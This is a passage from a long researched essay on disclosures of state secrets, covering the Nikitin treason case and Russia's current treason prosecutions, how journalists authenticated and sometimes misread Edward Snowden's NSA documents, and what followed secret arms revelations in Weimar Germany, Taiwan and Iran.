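Nikitin would probably lose today. Meduza's *100 convictions and just one acquittal* (2018) reports that the rights group Team 29 found about 100 convictions for treason or espionage in twenty years and a single acquittal, presumably Nikitin's. A jury also acquitted the physicist Valentin Danilov after finding that the material he gave to Chinese clients had been declassified more than ten years earlier, Times Higher Education reported. But prosecutors appealed, and he was convicted at a second trial. Since 2008, people accused of treason have had no right to a jury.

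Russia has also closed two of the gaps that saved Nikitin. It now has a published list of secrets, and since 1997 the treason law has covered helping foreign organisations as well as foreign states. Parliament widened the offence again in 2012 to include "other assistance". Team 29 thought this could cover almost any help to a foreigner.

Convictions for treason, espionage and related offences have risen steeply since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russian courts convicted 284 people in the first half of 2026, more than the 170 convicted in all the years before the invasion, according to data from the rights group First Department cited in Memorial's *Number of 'high treason' and 'espionage' cases this year exceeds total* (2026). Sentences averaged nearly sixteen years, and the authorities withheld the names of 74 percent of those convicted. Charter 97 (2025), using the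 same group's data, reported that every verdict in the first half of 2025 was a conviction. Outsiders now have fewer official figures for checking these counts because Russia took two decades of court statistics offline in April 2026, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Removes 2 Decades of Court Statistics From Public Access* (2026).

These numbers are an imperfect guide to how a case like Nikitin's would end today. Many recent cases concern the war, and *Majority of Treason Cases in Russia Result of Provocations by FSB* (Goble, 2026) reports that Yevgeny Smirnov, a First Department lawyer, says security officers provoked most of the offences. Few, if any, of the defendants whose cases are public had written an environmental report.

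The conditions that helped Nikitin have largely disappeared. He chose his own lawyer, the Council of Europe sent a rapporteur to examine his case, and reporters and Western diplomats filled the room at the final hearing. In 2025 a military court sentenced Andrey Veryanov, a self-taught geologist accused of trying to confuse Russian air defences, to 24 years. The trial was entirely closed, and his state-appointed lawyer was bound by a non-disclosure agreement, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *A most unusual man*.

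### The waste, Bellona and Nikitin

The prosecution disrupted Bellona's work long before the verdict. In October 1996 customs officers at St Petersburg airport seized more than 1,500 copies of the report, and the authorities later refused visas to the group's staff. In its verdict, the City Court found no state secrets in the report but ordered the destruction of 1,553 copies held as evidence. Bellona's president, Frederic Hauge, said the case had severely hampered the clean-up of the fleet's waste.

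In 2017 Russia began shipping spent nuclear fuel out of Andreyeva Bay, the Northern Fleet's largest storage site for it, with money from Norway and other Western countries. Most of that cooperation ended after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and Bellona now describes the system for managing Russia's nuclear legacy as "crumbling". Bellona can no longer work in Russia because the government declared it an "undesirable organisation" in April 2023, which makes taking part in its activities an offence.

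Nikitin refused to join his wife and child in Canada while he faced the charges. After the final ruling, he went back to environmental work and ran Bellona's office in St Petersburg.

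## How did Edward Snowden's documents reach the public, and how were they authenticated?

Edward Snowden gave journalists US government documents, whereas Nikitin had given Bellona a text he wrote himself. Official documents can be quicker to check. In June 2013 reporters spent three days in Hong Kong deciding whether Snowden was genuine, and the US government confirmed the first document within about a day of its publication. Understanding the documents took longer. Two newspapers misread a genuine NSA presentation in their first stories about it, and it took two official reviews to show how little one of the programs had achieved.

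### Phone records and PRISM

*The Guardian*'s first story, on 5 June 2013, was about a secret court order to the telephone company Verizon. According to The Washington Times (2013), the order ran from 25 April to 19 July and required Verizon to give the NSA daily records of all calls in its systems, including calls within the United States. Other companies received similar orders, and the court renewed them about every ninety days.

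The records showed which numbers had been in contact, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The NSA kept them for five years. An analyst could search them only by starting from a number that one of 22 designated officials had reason to link to terrorism, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014). The search returned every number in contact with the first one, then the contacts of those numbers, and occasionally went a third step. The President's Review Group, a panel of five experts who advised Barack Obama, gave an example in which each number has 100 contacts. Three steps would then reach

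100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000 numbers

The legal basis was Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which lets the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation. In May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, agreed that the law could cover nearly all of a company's call records, because the NSA said it needed the whole set to find the few that mattered. From late 2001 until then, the NSA had collected the records on the president's authority alone.

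PRISM collected the content of messages under a different law, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which let the NSA collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States without individual warrants. A 41-slide internal presentation, dated April 2013, listed nine companies as sources, including Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Apple. Analysts needed only 51 percent confidence that a target was foreign. They also collected the messages of Americans who were in contact with a target.

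Outsiders had suspected some of this for years. *The New York Times* revealed in 2005 that the NSA was intercepting some Americans' international calls and emails without warrants, and *USA Today* reported in 2006 that the agency was collecting phone records in bulk. Section 702 was a published law that Congress had debated. Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, who knew the secret details, warned repeatedly that the surveillance laws allowed more than the public realised, but they could not say how. The public had no proof that the phone collection was continuing, and did not know how the court interpreted the word "relevant" or which companies were in PRISM.

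In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the people suing could not show that the NSA was likely to have intercepted their communications.

At a public hearing on 12 March 2013, Wyden asked the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all" on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir", and then "Not wittingly". After the Verizon order came out, he first called this the "least untruthful" answer he could give in public. He later apologised to the Senate committee for a "clearly erroneous" statement and said he had not been thinking of the phone program. That explanation is hard to accept because Wyden's office had sent him the question a day in advance. However, a truthful answer would have exposed a classified program.

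### From Hawaii to Hong Kong

Snowden was 29 and had no university degree. He had worked on computer security for the CIA in Geneva, then for companies that supplied staff to the NSA in Japan, Maryland and Hawaii. In early 2013 he moved to Booz Allen Hamilton, also an NSA contractor. He later said he took the job because it gave him access to lists of computers the NSA had hacked (quoted in The Guardian's *White House*, 2013).

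In late 2012 Snowden tried to contact Glenn Greenwald, a *Guardian* columnist who lived in Brazil. Greenwald did not install the encryption software needed for a secure conversation, so Snowden turned to the American filmmaker Laura Poitras, according to Zhang's *Snowden just wanted a debate, Guardian reporter says* (2015). Poitras had learned to encrypt her work because American officials routinely inspected her equipment when she travelled. She worried that her anonymous source might not be legitimate, according to Harris's *Part 2*, a chapter from a history of the Pulitzer Prize. In February 2013 she asked Barton Gellman, a former *Washington Post* reporter, how to tell whether the documents were real.

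Snowden expected large news organisations to delay or weaken the story. In May he asked Gellman to guarantee that the *Post* would publish the whole PRISM presentation within 72 hours. He planned to seek asylum and also wanted the paper to post a cryptographic key online so he could show an embassy that he was the source. Gellman refused to promise anything. The *Post* eventually printed four of the slides after asking officials what harm publication might do. Gellman's account appears in *The Washington Post, by The Washington Post*, published by The Pulitzer Prizes.

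Snowden told his supervisor that he needed treatment for epilepsy and flew to Hong Kong on 20 May. Greenwald had already received software for encrypted chat, which Snowden used to send him about twenty sample documents. Greenwald took them to *The Guardian*'s New York office on 31 May, and its editor, Janine Gibson, sent him and Poitras to Hong Kong with a veteran reporter, Ewen MacAskill. On the plane Poitras brought out a second set of 3,000 to 4,000 documents, according to *The first rendezvous in Kowloon*, Gulf News' extract from Luke Harding's book on the case.

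Greenwald and Poitras had arranged to look for a man holding a Rubik's cube and to exchange agreed phrases with him. Greenwald expected an official of about sixty. When Snowden appeared in jeans and a T-shirt, Greenwald wondered whether he was the source's son.

Snowden wanted the PRISM story published quickly but otherwise left the choice of stories to the journalists. He told Gellman he did not want anyone to say he had released the documents "recklessly and unreviewed", an accusation made against Chelsea Manning, the soldier who had given military and diplomatic files to WikiLeaks. Greenwald and Poitras received the fullest sets, and Gellman had a large share. Poitras also worked with the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, and *The Guardian* gave copies of its British material to *The New York Times* and the investigative website ProPublica.

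Spreading the documents made them very hard to suppress. In July 2013 the British government pressed *The Guardian* to give up or destroy its London copy. Staff broke up the computers in the basement while two technicians from GCHQ, Britain's equivalent of the NSA, watched. The paper kept reporting from New York.

The arrangement also let private companies decide which state secrets to reveal. Harris quotes the columnist Michael Kinsley, who objected that newspapers should not have the final say. Both newspapers let officials argue against publishing particular details, but the editors decided what to publish.

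### Checking Snowden and his documents

Gibson feared that the story might be a hoax. A reporter would normally ask around discreetly about a source's identity, but here that might have alerted the NSA, so the team had to rely mainly on Snowden himself and what he had brought.

**Identity and employment.** Greenwald, MacAskill and Poitras (2013) report in *Edward Snowden* that Snowden showed the reporters his CIA identification and an expired diplomatic passport and gave them his social security number. MacAskill (2017) writes in *Edward Snowden, whistleblowing and the meaning of trust* that the identity cards would have been easy to fake. He was more reassured that Snowden answered every personal question, did not ask for money and did not want to stay anonymous.

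MacAskill took Snowden through his life story on two successive days. On the second, Snowden added that he had trained with the US Special Forces and had broken both legs jumping off a bunk bed. This sounded to MacAskill like something a fantasist would invent, and he briefly thought he would have to tell the paper to stop publication. Further questions persuaded him, but the number of documents did more to settle his doubts.

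Snowden could explain the surveillance programs in detail as he went through the files on his laptop. Forging thousands of consistent technical documents and learning to discuss them fluently would have been extremely difficult, though MacAskill did not think it impossible. The documents' appearance was a poor guide to their authenticity, since the first diagrams MacAskill saw looked "suspiciously amateurish" to him.

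The Verizon order contained more details that the reporters could compare with known facts. It cited an existing law, named the court, the company and the dates, and included a declassification date in 2038. Greenwald had practised constitutional law, so he could judge whether it read like a real order. But the surveillance court published almost none of its opinions, so there were few genuine examples to compare it with, and a skilled forger could have copied a legal format.

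By then MacAskill was "99% sure". He sent Gibson the agreed code phrase, "The Guinness is good", to tell her he thought Snowden was genuine.

Gibson told the White House and the NSA what *The Guardian* was about to publish and gave them four hours to comment. Officials on the conference call included the deputy directors of the FBI and the NSA and the chief lawyer from Clapper's office. They asked her not to publish. One of them shouted that "no serious news organisation" would run the story, according to Gulf News' *My primary fear is that they will come after my family*, another extract from Harding's book. None of them said the order was a forgery, which would have been the simplest way to stop her. MacAskill says this was when the team knew for certain that the order was real. The paper published the story just after seven that evening.

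This test depended on officials being willing to talk. In 1986 Israel confirmed Vanunu's job but would not discuss his evidence, so *The Sunday Times* had to rely on physicists. A government that expected reporters to call could refuse to comment on every document, genuine or fake.

**Official confirmation.** On 6 June, in ODNI's *DNI Statement on Recent Unauthorized Disclosures of Classified Information* (2013), Clapper condemned the disclosure of a "top secret U.S. court document". He complained that the article had left out the safeguards, and he declassified some of the program's rules to describe them. He also confirmed PRISM that evening and released more details on 8 June. No other government in these cases had admitted a secret program so quickly.

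Snowden named himself on 9 June. His employer, Booz Allen, confirmed that he had worked there for less than three months and later gave his salary as $122,000, compared with the roughly $200,000 he had mentioned to reporters. The company's statement was the first public, independent proof of his job, and it came after the documents had been confirmed.

### How two newspapers misread PRISM

The *Post* published its PRISM story on 6 June, minutes before *The Guardian*. The *Post* reported that the NSA and FBI were "tapping directly into the central servers" of nine companies, which "participate knowingly". *The Guardian* also reported direct access, and both papers relied on a slide that described collection "directly from the servers" of the companies.

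Seven of the nine companies denied it within hours. The *Post* then removed the words "participate knowingly" and added that the slide's author might have been imprecise, according to The Next Web's *WaPost backtracks on claim tech companies ‘participate knowingly’ in PRISM data collection* (2013). Another classified report the *Post* had described analysts sending instructions to equipment on company-controlled premises, not to the companies' own servers. *The Guardian* took longer to publish a clarification, as Mediaite's *Fulsome Prism Blues* complained.

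Later official accounts described a more limited process, in which the government gave a company a target's email address or other identifier and the company had to hand over the matching communications. On the slide, "directly" probably distinguished this process from the NSA's other main method, intercepting traffic as it passed through internet cables. NSA analysts would have understood that, but outsiders took the word to mean that the agency could search the servers at will.

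The companies' denials were also easy to misread. Apple said it had never heard of PRISM, which could be true because PRISM was an internal government name. When an NSA lawyer later said the companies had known about the collection, some reports concluded that the companies had lied. Techdirt's *Don't Fall For Misleading Story Being Spread By NSA* pointed out that the companies had denied giving direct access but had not denied complying with legal orders.

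Competition probably contributed to the mistake. The *Post*'s editors had been preparing the story in secret and rushed to finish it once *The Guardian* published the Verizon order. Clapper complained that first evening of numerous inaccuracies but did not identify any. None of the earlier checks would have caught the error, because Snowden was genuine, the slides were authentic and the program existed. To catch it, the reporters needed someone who knew how the system worked, or more time with the second report.

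### What the disclosures changed

In June 2013 Obama told the intelligence agencies to publish as much as they safely could about the programs. Over the next year Clapper released thousands of pages, according to ODNI (2014). The oversight board noted that nearly all of them concerned programs Snowden had already exposed.

Some of the released papers were more damaging than the Verizon order. In 2009, four years before the public knew the program existed, the surveillance court learned that the NSA was checking incoming phone records against a list of numbers, almost 90 percent of which did not meet the required standard of suspicion. The NSA had done this for two and a half years. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that the agency had broken the privacy rules so often that this part of the system had "never functioned effectively". The NSA's director conceded that no single person had fully understood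 how the system was put together. The judge found the violations unintentional, and the oversight board later saw no evidence of bad faith.

Two reviews then examined whether the phone program had been useful. In December 2013 the President's Review Group reported that the NSA had run searches on 288 phone numbers in 2012 and passed twelve tips to the FBI. The group judged the program "not essential to preventing attacks" and thought investigators could have obtained the same information in time with ordinary court orders.

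The oversight board went further in January 2014, reporting that it could find no investigation of a terrorist threat to the country that the phone records had materially helped. In seven years the program had arguably identified one previously unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. The board also concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the program, partly because records of everyone's calls could not all be "relevant" to an investigation. Two of its five members dissented.

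Michael Morell, a former CIA deputy director who had served on the Review Group, wrote days after its report that such a program would probably have prevented the attacks of September 2001. The leaders of both congressional intelligence committees also defended it, according to the Center for Security Policy's *A Critique of the Recommendations*. Seven years without a clear success do not prove that the program would be useless against a rare, very large attack, but its defenders had to explain why the NSA needed everyone's records when it could ask the phone companies for a suspect's records.

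Congress chose that narrower method. The USA FREEDOM Act, which Obama signed on 2 June 2015, left the records with the companies and let the NSA request those linked to a particular suspect. Bulk collection ended that November. The NSA shut down the replacement program in 2019. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found in 2020 that the program had cost about $100 million and had only twice in four years given the FBI information it did not already have. MacAskill calls the reform modest, which is fair because the law did not end PRISM, and Congress renewed Section 702 in 2018 and 2024.

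Courts also ruled on the programs Snowden had revealed:

| Date | Court | Finding | Limits of the ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 May 2015 | US appeals court, New York | Section 215 did not authorise bulk collection of phone records | Did not decide whether it was constitutional |
| 2 September 2020 | US appeals court, San Francisco | The phone program broke surveillance law and may have been unconstitutional | Upheld the defendants' convictions |
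| 25 May 2021 | European Court of Human Rights, Strasbourg | Britain's bulk interception violated rights to privacy and free expression | Allowed bulk interception with stronger safeguards |

The Verizon order made the 2015 ruling possible because it let the American Civil Liberties Union, a Verizon customer, show that the NSA had collected its records. The plaintiffs in the 2013 Section 702 case had no such proof. The 2020 case concerned Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver convicted of sending money to the Somali militant group al-Shabaab. He was the one suspect the program had arguably identified. Officials had cited his case as proof that the program worked, but the judges said the classified record did not support the officials' public statements.

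The judges in Strasbourg objected that no independent body approved Britain's interception in advance. They found no violation in the rules under which Britain received intelligence from the United States, including material from PRISM. The rulings therefore supported Snowden's complaint about the phone program much more than his complaint about PRISM.

### The case against him

In September 2016, the House Intelligence Committee published a summary of its investigation, which members of both parties had approved unanimously. It published a redacted version of the full report that December. The committee said that Snowden had removed about 1.5 million documents, most of which concerned military, defence and intelligence programs and had nothing to do with Americans' privacy. It also said that the government had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars limiting the damage.

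Snowden's supporters dispute the total, and it may include files he copied but never gave to anyone. The journalists have published only a small part of what they received, but their stories went well beyond domestic surveillance. In August 2013, for example, the *Post* described the secret $52.6 billion budget of the American spy agencies, though it withheld many details.

Snowden's claim that he "carefully evaluated every single document" to make sure that disclosing it served the public interest is hard to believe, because the archive held tens of thousands of files. His better defence is that he relied on journalists to choose what to publish. This made the publication of harmful material less likely, but he still had to trust several people in different countries to keep the rest secure. He also argued that foreigners have a right to privacy, which could justify disclosing mass surveillance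 abroad but not every file about military operations.

The committee called Snowden a "serial exaggerator and fabricator". It said he had left the army because of shin splints, not broken legs, and had never obtained the equivalent of a high school diploma. Gellman replied that the army had diagnosed stress fractures in both legs and that Maryland's records showed he had obtained the diploma. The committee had agreed not to interview people who might be witnesses at a trial, which limited what it could learn firsthand.

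The committee's doubts about his motives have more support. Snowden later said that Clapper's denial to Congress in March 2013 had been his breaking point. The committee noted that he had started copying documents in bulk eight months earlier, and by March he had already approached Greenwald and Poitras. The denial may have strengthened his resolve, but it cannot have prompted him to start. The committee also faulted him for not complaining through official channels, while Snowden pointed to NSA employees who had done so and suffered for it.

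Russia's role is the most contested part of the case. Critics claimed that Snowden's first days in Hong Kong were unaccounted for and that he might have spent them with Chinese or Russian agents. The Intercept (2017) traced the claim to a passing, unsourced line in *The Wall Street Journal* and published hotel records that placed him at the Mira from 21 May. He left for Moscow on 23 June with help from WikiLeaks, intending to continue to Latin America. The US government had cancelled his passport, so he was stranded at the Moscow airport.

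Snowden says he gave all his documents to the journalists in Hong Kong and took none to Russia. The House committee said he had been in contact with Russian intelligence since he arrived in Russia, but it redacted the evidence. It also cited a Russian politician, Frants Klintsevich, who had said Snowden shared intelligence. Klintsevich appeared to be describing only what he assumed security services would do.

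In *Przypadki Edika Snieżkina*, Orliński (2026) describes once seeing Snowden as a hero stranded in Moscow by chance, but no longer believing in coincidences involving Russia. That is a reason for suspicion, not evidence that Snowden was an agent. Russian intelligence would certainly have wanted to question him, and he depends on the Russian government for his safety. Neither fact shows whether he told it anything or affects the authenticity of documents that the US government confirmed.

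### Charges and exile

Prosecutors filed a criminal complaint on 14 June 2013, five days after Snowden revealed his name. They charged him with theft of government property and two offences under the Espionage Act, each punishable by up to ten years in prison. He has never been tried on these charges. Snowden has said he would return to the United States if a jury could consider why he acted, but American courts do not allow a public-interest defence to such charges.

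In 2019 the US government sued Snowden for publishing his memoir, *Permanent Record*, without letting the CIA and NSA review it first. A judge later ordered him to give up more than $5 million in earnings from the book and his speeches.

Snowden spent nearly six weeks in the transit area of Moscow's Sheremetyevo airport before Russia granted him a year's asylum on 1 August 2013. Russia gave him a three-year residence permit in 2014 and permanent residence in 2020, and Vladimir Putin made him a citizen by decree in September 2022.

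In October 2026 Snowden was still living in Moscow. Lenta.ru reported that his lawyer, Anatoly Kucherena, said neither Snowden nor his wife and children had received special treatment in applying for citizenship. MacAskill has argued that Snowden should be allowed to move to western Europe, but thinks this is almost as unlikely as a return to the United States.

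## What followed in Germany, Taiwan and Iran when secret arms work was revealed?

American judges and members of Congress could act on Snowden's documents because American law governed the programs he exposed. When secret work breaks a promise to other countries, enforcement usually depends on those countries. The powers that had disarmed Germany after the First World War took no visible action when a Berlin weekly described the country's hidden air force in 1929. The United States shut down Taiwan's nuclear weapons program within about a year of a senior engineer's defection in 1988. In Iran, inspectors took six months to confirm that the sites an exile group had named existed, but governments then spent years trying to limit what Iran did there.

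### Germany's hidden air force

The Versailles Treaty forbade Germany to have military or naval air forces, but the German army was secretly building an air force and training pilots in the Soviet Union.

Walter Kreiser, an aircraft designer and journalist, wrote about aviation for *Die Weltbühne* ("The World Stage"), a left-wing weekly. On 12 March 1929 it published an article he wrote under the pseudonym Heinz Jäger. Most of the article dealt with general questions about German aviation. The last page and a half described the army's links with the aviation industry, including a secret military department at the Johannisthal-Adlershof airfield in Berlin and the army's work with the airline Lufthansa at a flight centre on the coast.

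Prosecutors opened a case that August, but the government could not agree on what to do. More details might leak if it ignored the article, but if it prosecuted, it would in effect be admitting that Germany was violating the treaty. The foreign ministry, which was preparing for a disarmament conference in Geneva, held up the trial for more than two years.

The court finally heard the case in November 1931, behind closed doors. Officials from the defence and transport ministries testified that the article was true and that its contents should have stayed secret. The defence wanted to call nineteen witnesses to prove that foreign governments had long known about the activities, but the judges refused to hear any of them. The magazine's editor, Carl von Ossietzky, said he had only wanted to criticise the budget. The court convicted both men of betraying military secrets and sentenced them to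 eighteen months in prison. It held that citizens owed their country loyalty and could not denounce treaty violations on their own initiative.

Kreiser fled to France. Ossietzky stayed and served 227 days before a Christmas amnesty freed him in 1932. The Nazis arrested him again on 28 February 1933, after the Reichstag fire, and sent him to a concentration camp. While a prisoner, he won the Nobel Peace Prize for 1935, despite the objection that he was a convicted traitor. He died in Berlin in May 1938, still under guard. His 1932 prison term was clearly punishment for the article, but the Nazis had many other reasons to persecute him. In 1992 Germany's Federal Court of Justice declined to reopen the case.

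Allied arms inspectors had left Germany early in 1927, so nobody could check Kreiser's claims on the spot. They left even though the *Manchester Guardian* and a former head of government, Philipp Scheidemann, had described the army's secret dealings with the Soviet Union only weeks before. The League of Nations could still order an investigation but never did. The treaty powers had been able to put pressure on Germany when they chose to, as France did in 1923 when it occupied the Ruhr over unpaid reparations, but by 1929 they no longer wanted to. Britain and France wanted a settlement with Germany, and in 1930 they withdrew their last troops from the Rhineland five years early. When Hitler's government announced in March 1935 that Germany had an air force, the other powers let Germany keep it.

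### Taiwan's promises

After China tested a nuclear weapon in 1964, Taiwan's leaders doubted that the United States would risk a nuclear war to defend them, according to The Diplomat's *Taiwan’s 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* (2019). They secretly set out to acquire everything needed to build a bomb quickly, without building one. A research reactor bought from Canada could produce the plutonium, but Taiwan also needed a plant to separate it from the used fuel.

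*U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) describes secret American protests to Taiwan in 1976, 1977 and 1978, after diplomats and inspectors found signs of work on plutonium separation and uranium enrichment. International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors played a vital role in uncovering the activity, according to *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed* (Institute for Science and International Security, 1997). Premier Chiang Ching-kuo promised to stop and even offered to pay for American scientists to live in Taiwan and work anywhere in its nuclear program. He also complained that Washington treated Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate".

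Taiwan did not keep its promises for long. In 1985 General Hau Pei-tsun, the chief of the general staff, ordered the country's nuclear institute to develop the ability to produce weapons within three to six months. The military thought it could hold out against a Chinese attack for only that long, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program*, which summarises a book by David Albright and Andrea Stricker. Taiwan had also begun building another plutonium separation plant, which would have broken its commitments to the United States.

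### Chang Hsien-yi and the closure

Colonel Chang Hsien-yi was the deputy director of the nuclear institute. He had trained at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, and back in Taiwan he led the writing of computer codes to simulate nuclear explosions. *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*, Cheung's CNN interview with Chang, reports that the CIA approached him in 1980 and gave him a lie-detector test to make sure he was not a double agent. He became a regular informant in 1984. Every few months he met a case officer he knew as "Mark" at safe houses around Taipei, where he answered questions about the institute's projects and checked intelligence the CIA had from other sources. He also photographed documents for the agency.

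The CIA brought Chang out of Taiwan in January 1988. The Diplomat reports that American officials thought his information was so specific that Taiwanese intelligence could trace it to him, and that a trial would embarrass both governments. His wife, Betty, took their three children to Tokyo on 8 January for what she thought was a holiday. Chang flew out the next day on a false passport. In Tokyo a stranger handed Betty a letter from him, and she learned that he had been working for the CIA and that they would never go home, according to the BBC's *The man who helped prevent a nuclear crisis*.

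Chiang Ching-kuo, by then president, died on 13 January. The Reagan administration had decided in 1987 to end the program because it feared that Hau would seize power after Chiang's death and order the institute to build weapons. Chiang's successor, Lee Teng-hui, was a reformer, and Washington immediately put pressure on him.

American officials then visited the institute and found the plutonium facility. Burr calls it a hot cell, a shielded room for handling highly radioactive material, while Albright and Stricker describe a fairly large plant that was still under construction. Taiwan had not yet separated any plutonium there. Washington insisted that Taiwan dismantle the facility and shut down the research reactor, and that Lee sign a new pledge to give up nuclear weapons research. American specialists supervised the work. Fifty trucks filled the separation plant with concrete, using most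 of what the island produced that day.

Taiwan also gave up its heavy water, which the reactor needed to run. The National Archives' *ISCAP Decisions Table 2014* (2014) lists several declassified State Department papers from May and June 1988 on shipping the heavy water to the United States, and two from October on visits to the military institute that had run the weapons project. By the end of the year American officials had few remaining concerns about the program, though removing the reactor's used fuel took longer.

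Taiwan's government denied that it had planned to make weapons. In March 1988 the defence minister announced a warrant for Chang's arrest, and Taipei newspapers reported that he might have fled with confidential blueprints, according to the Los Angeles Times. Chang told the BBC that he took no documents. He said the Americans already had the evidence and needed him only to corroborate it. Some of that evidence presumably came from the papers he had photographed over the previous four years. Hau later supported part of Chang's account. Taipei Times (2000) quoted him as saying that the military's scientists had simulated nuclear tests on a computer, the work Chang said he had led.

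Chang was not Washington's only source. In 1966 a history professor with contacts in the security services told the American embassy that President Chiang Kai-shek was behind a nuclear weapons effort, according to Burr's *New Archival Evidence on Taiwanese "Nuclear Intentions", 1966-1976* (1999). Albright and Stricker conclude that Chang was not yet spying in the 1970s, so someone else probably informed the Americans then. State Department papers show that the two governments were discussing removing the reactor's used fuel as early as 1986.

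Albright nevertheless considers Chang the most important informant. He told CNN that Taiwan's civilian cover stories were "unbelievably good" and that American officials had not known how to get past them until Chang supplied evidence Taiwan couldn't deny. Albright admires Chang, and many of the American records were still classified when Burr wrote in 2007. But the order of events supports Albright's view, since earlier protests had led only to promises, while a plant was demolished after the protest backed by Chang's evidence. Chiang's death and Lee's need for American support also made 1988 an unusually good time to press Taiwan.

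### Traitor or patriot

Chang says he acted for the good of the Taiwanese people. China had warned that it would use force if Taiwan acquired nuclear weapons, and he believed the threat. He also feared that ambitious politicians would use the weapons to try to retake the mainland. He told the BBC that the dying president's stepmother and a group of generals had set up a separate chain of command to speed up the program, though his own account is the main evidence for this.

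He has also said that he began to question the program after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. But he told CNN that he had already been informing for two years by then, so Chernobyl can only have strengthened his views. He told the BBC that his most important reason for agreeing to cooperate was that the Americans went to great lengths to assure him he would be safe.

Many people in Taiwan disagree with what Chang Hsien-yi did, including some who oppose nuclear weapons. Wang Ting-yu, a legislator from the Democratic Progressive Party, which opposes developing them, told the BBC that betraying one's country "cannot be forgiven". Chang Jung-feng, who had worked on President Lee's national security team, said the defection left the armed forces without a significant deterrent, according to Taipei Times (2017). Alexander Huang, who teaches strategic studies at Tamkang University, calls Chang Hsien-yi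 a traitor and argues that the weapons would have given Taiwan bargaining power with Beijing.

Su Tzu-yun, of Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research, thinks the loss has mattered little, because precision missiles can now destroy a landing force, which is what the military wanted small nuclear weapons for. Albright argues that a bomb would have made a Chinese attack more likely and might have led the United States to withdraw its support. China has not invaded in the decades since, but nobody can know what it would have done if Taiwan had built the bomb. Chang's critics also object that a colonel had no right to make such a decision for the whole island. The public had no say in the program either, because Taiwan in the 1980s was a dictatorship and kept it secret.

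The family settled in Idaho in 1990, and Chang worked at a government laboratory there until 2013. The arrest warrant lapsed in 2000, but he has never gone back to Taiwan. He said his one regret was not seeing his parents again before they died.

### Natanz and Arak

On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile group, held a press conference in Washington and revealed two secret nuclear sites in Iran, which it described as a nuclear fuel plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak, both under construction. The council was the political arm of the Mujahedin-e Khalq, an armed opposition movement that the United States then listed as a terrorist organisation, so it had a strong motive to make the Iranian government look dangerous. In December Albright's institute published commercial satellite pictures of Natanz and identified it as a plant for enriching uranium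 in centrifuges. The exiles had given the correct location but had described the plant's purpose only vaguely.

The council credited its own network inside Iran. But an adviser to the exiled son of the last shah later said that a friendly government had given the information to more than one opposition group because it did not want to be the public source. Many people took that government to be Israel. American officials have indicated that they were already watching the site. If a foreign intelligence service supplied the tip, it may have come from a satellite or an intercepted message rather than an insider.

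The IAEA could ask to see the sites, so it did not need to settle that question. Its director, Mohamed ElBaradei, expected to go in October 2002, but Iran delayed the visit until February 2003. At Natanz he saw a pilot plant with more than 100 of about 1,000 planned centrifuges installed, and underground halls meant for 50,000 more. Iran also acknowledged the heavy-water plant at Arak and later announced plans for a reactor there.

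Building these plants in secret was not necessarily a violation, because Iran's arrangements with the agency at the time did not require it to declare a new facility until 180 days before bringing nuclear material into it. Baker notes that inspectors look into suspected secret sites far more often under a stricter kind of agreement, the Additional Protocol, which Iran had not signed.

Inspectors found the violations when they followed up the visit. They established that Iran had imported 1.8 tonnes of uranium in 1991 without reporting it. They also asked to take samples at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran that the exiles had named. Iran refused until August 2003, and by then it had renovated the building. The samples still contained particles of enriched uranium, and in October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with some of the unreported uranium. In November the agency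 reported that Iran had hidden its centrifuge program for eighteen years, but that inspectors had so far found no evidence that the undeclared work was part of a weapons program.

Enforcement against Iran was much slower. In October 2003 Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment and sign an Additional Protocol, but it resumed enrichment in 2006. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions that December. A 2015 agreement limited Iran's nuclear program in return for sanctions relief, but the United States withdrew in 2018. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Natanz.

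### Whether disclosure needs an enforcer

| | Germany, 1929 | Taiwan, 1988 | Iran, 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Versailles ban on military aviation | Pledges to the United States | Duty to declare nuclear material |
| Who had leverage | Britain and France, which did not use it | The United States | No single state; UN sanctions from 2006 |
| Inspectors | Gone since 1927 | American teams and the IAEA | The IAEA, after delays |
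| Sites to visit | Airfields and a flight centre | Reactor and unfinished plutonium plant | Natanz, Arak and a Tehran workshop |
| Outcome | Rearmament continued | Program closed in about a year | Enrichment paused, then resumed |

The three cases suggest that disclosure stops a violation only if someone can and will enforce the commitment. Kreiser named places that inspectors could have visited, and officials confirmed his account in court, but no inspectors came. The Soviet biological program supports the same conclusion, since Pasechnik's evidence got Western experts into laboratories that they had no power to search.

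Taiwan was extremely dependent on the United States. Burr notes that Washington could do far more to discourage the nuclear ambitions of a dependent ally than those of a strong adversary such as China, whose bomb program it had been unable to stop in the 1960s. Albright and Stricker list what Taiwan stood to lose, including fuel for its nuclear power stations, imports for its defence industry and the protection of its closest ally. They draw confident lessons about putting pressure on Iran and North Korea, but concede that few countries are so exposed. Taiwan gave up the program even though its conflict with China was as dangerous as before.

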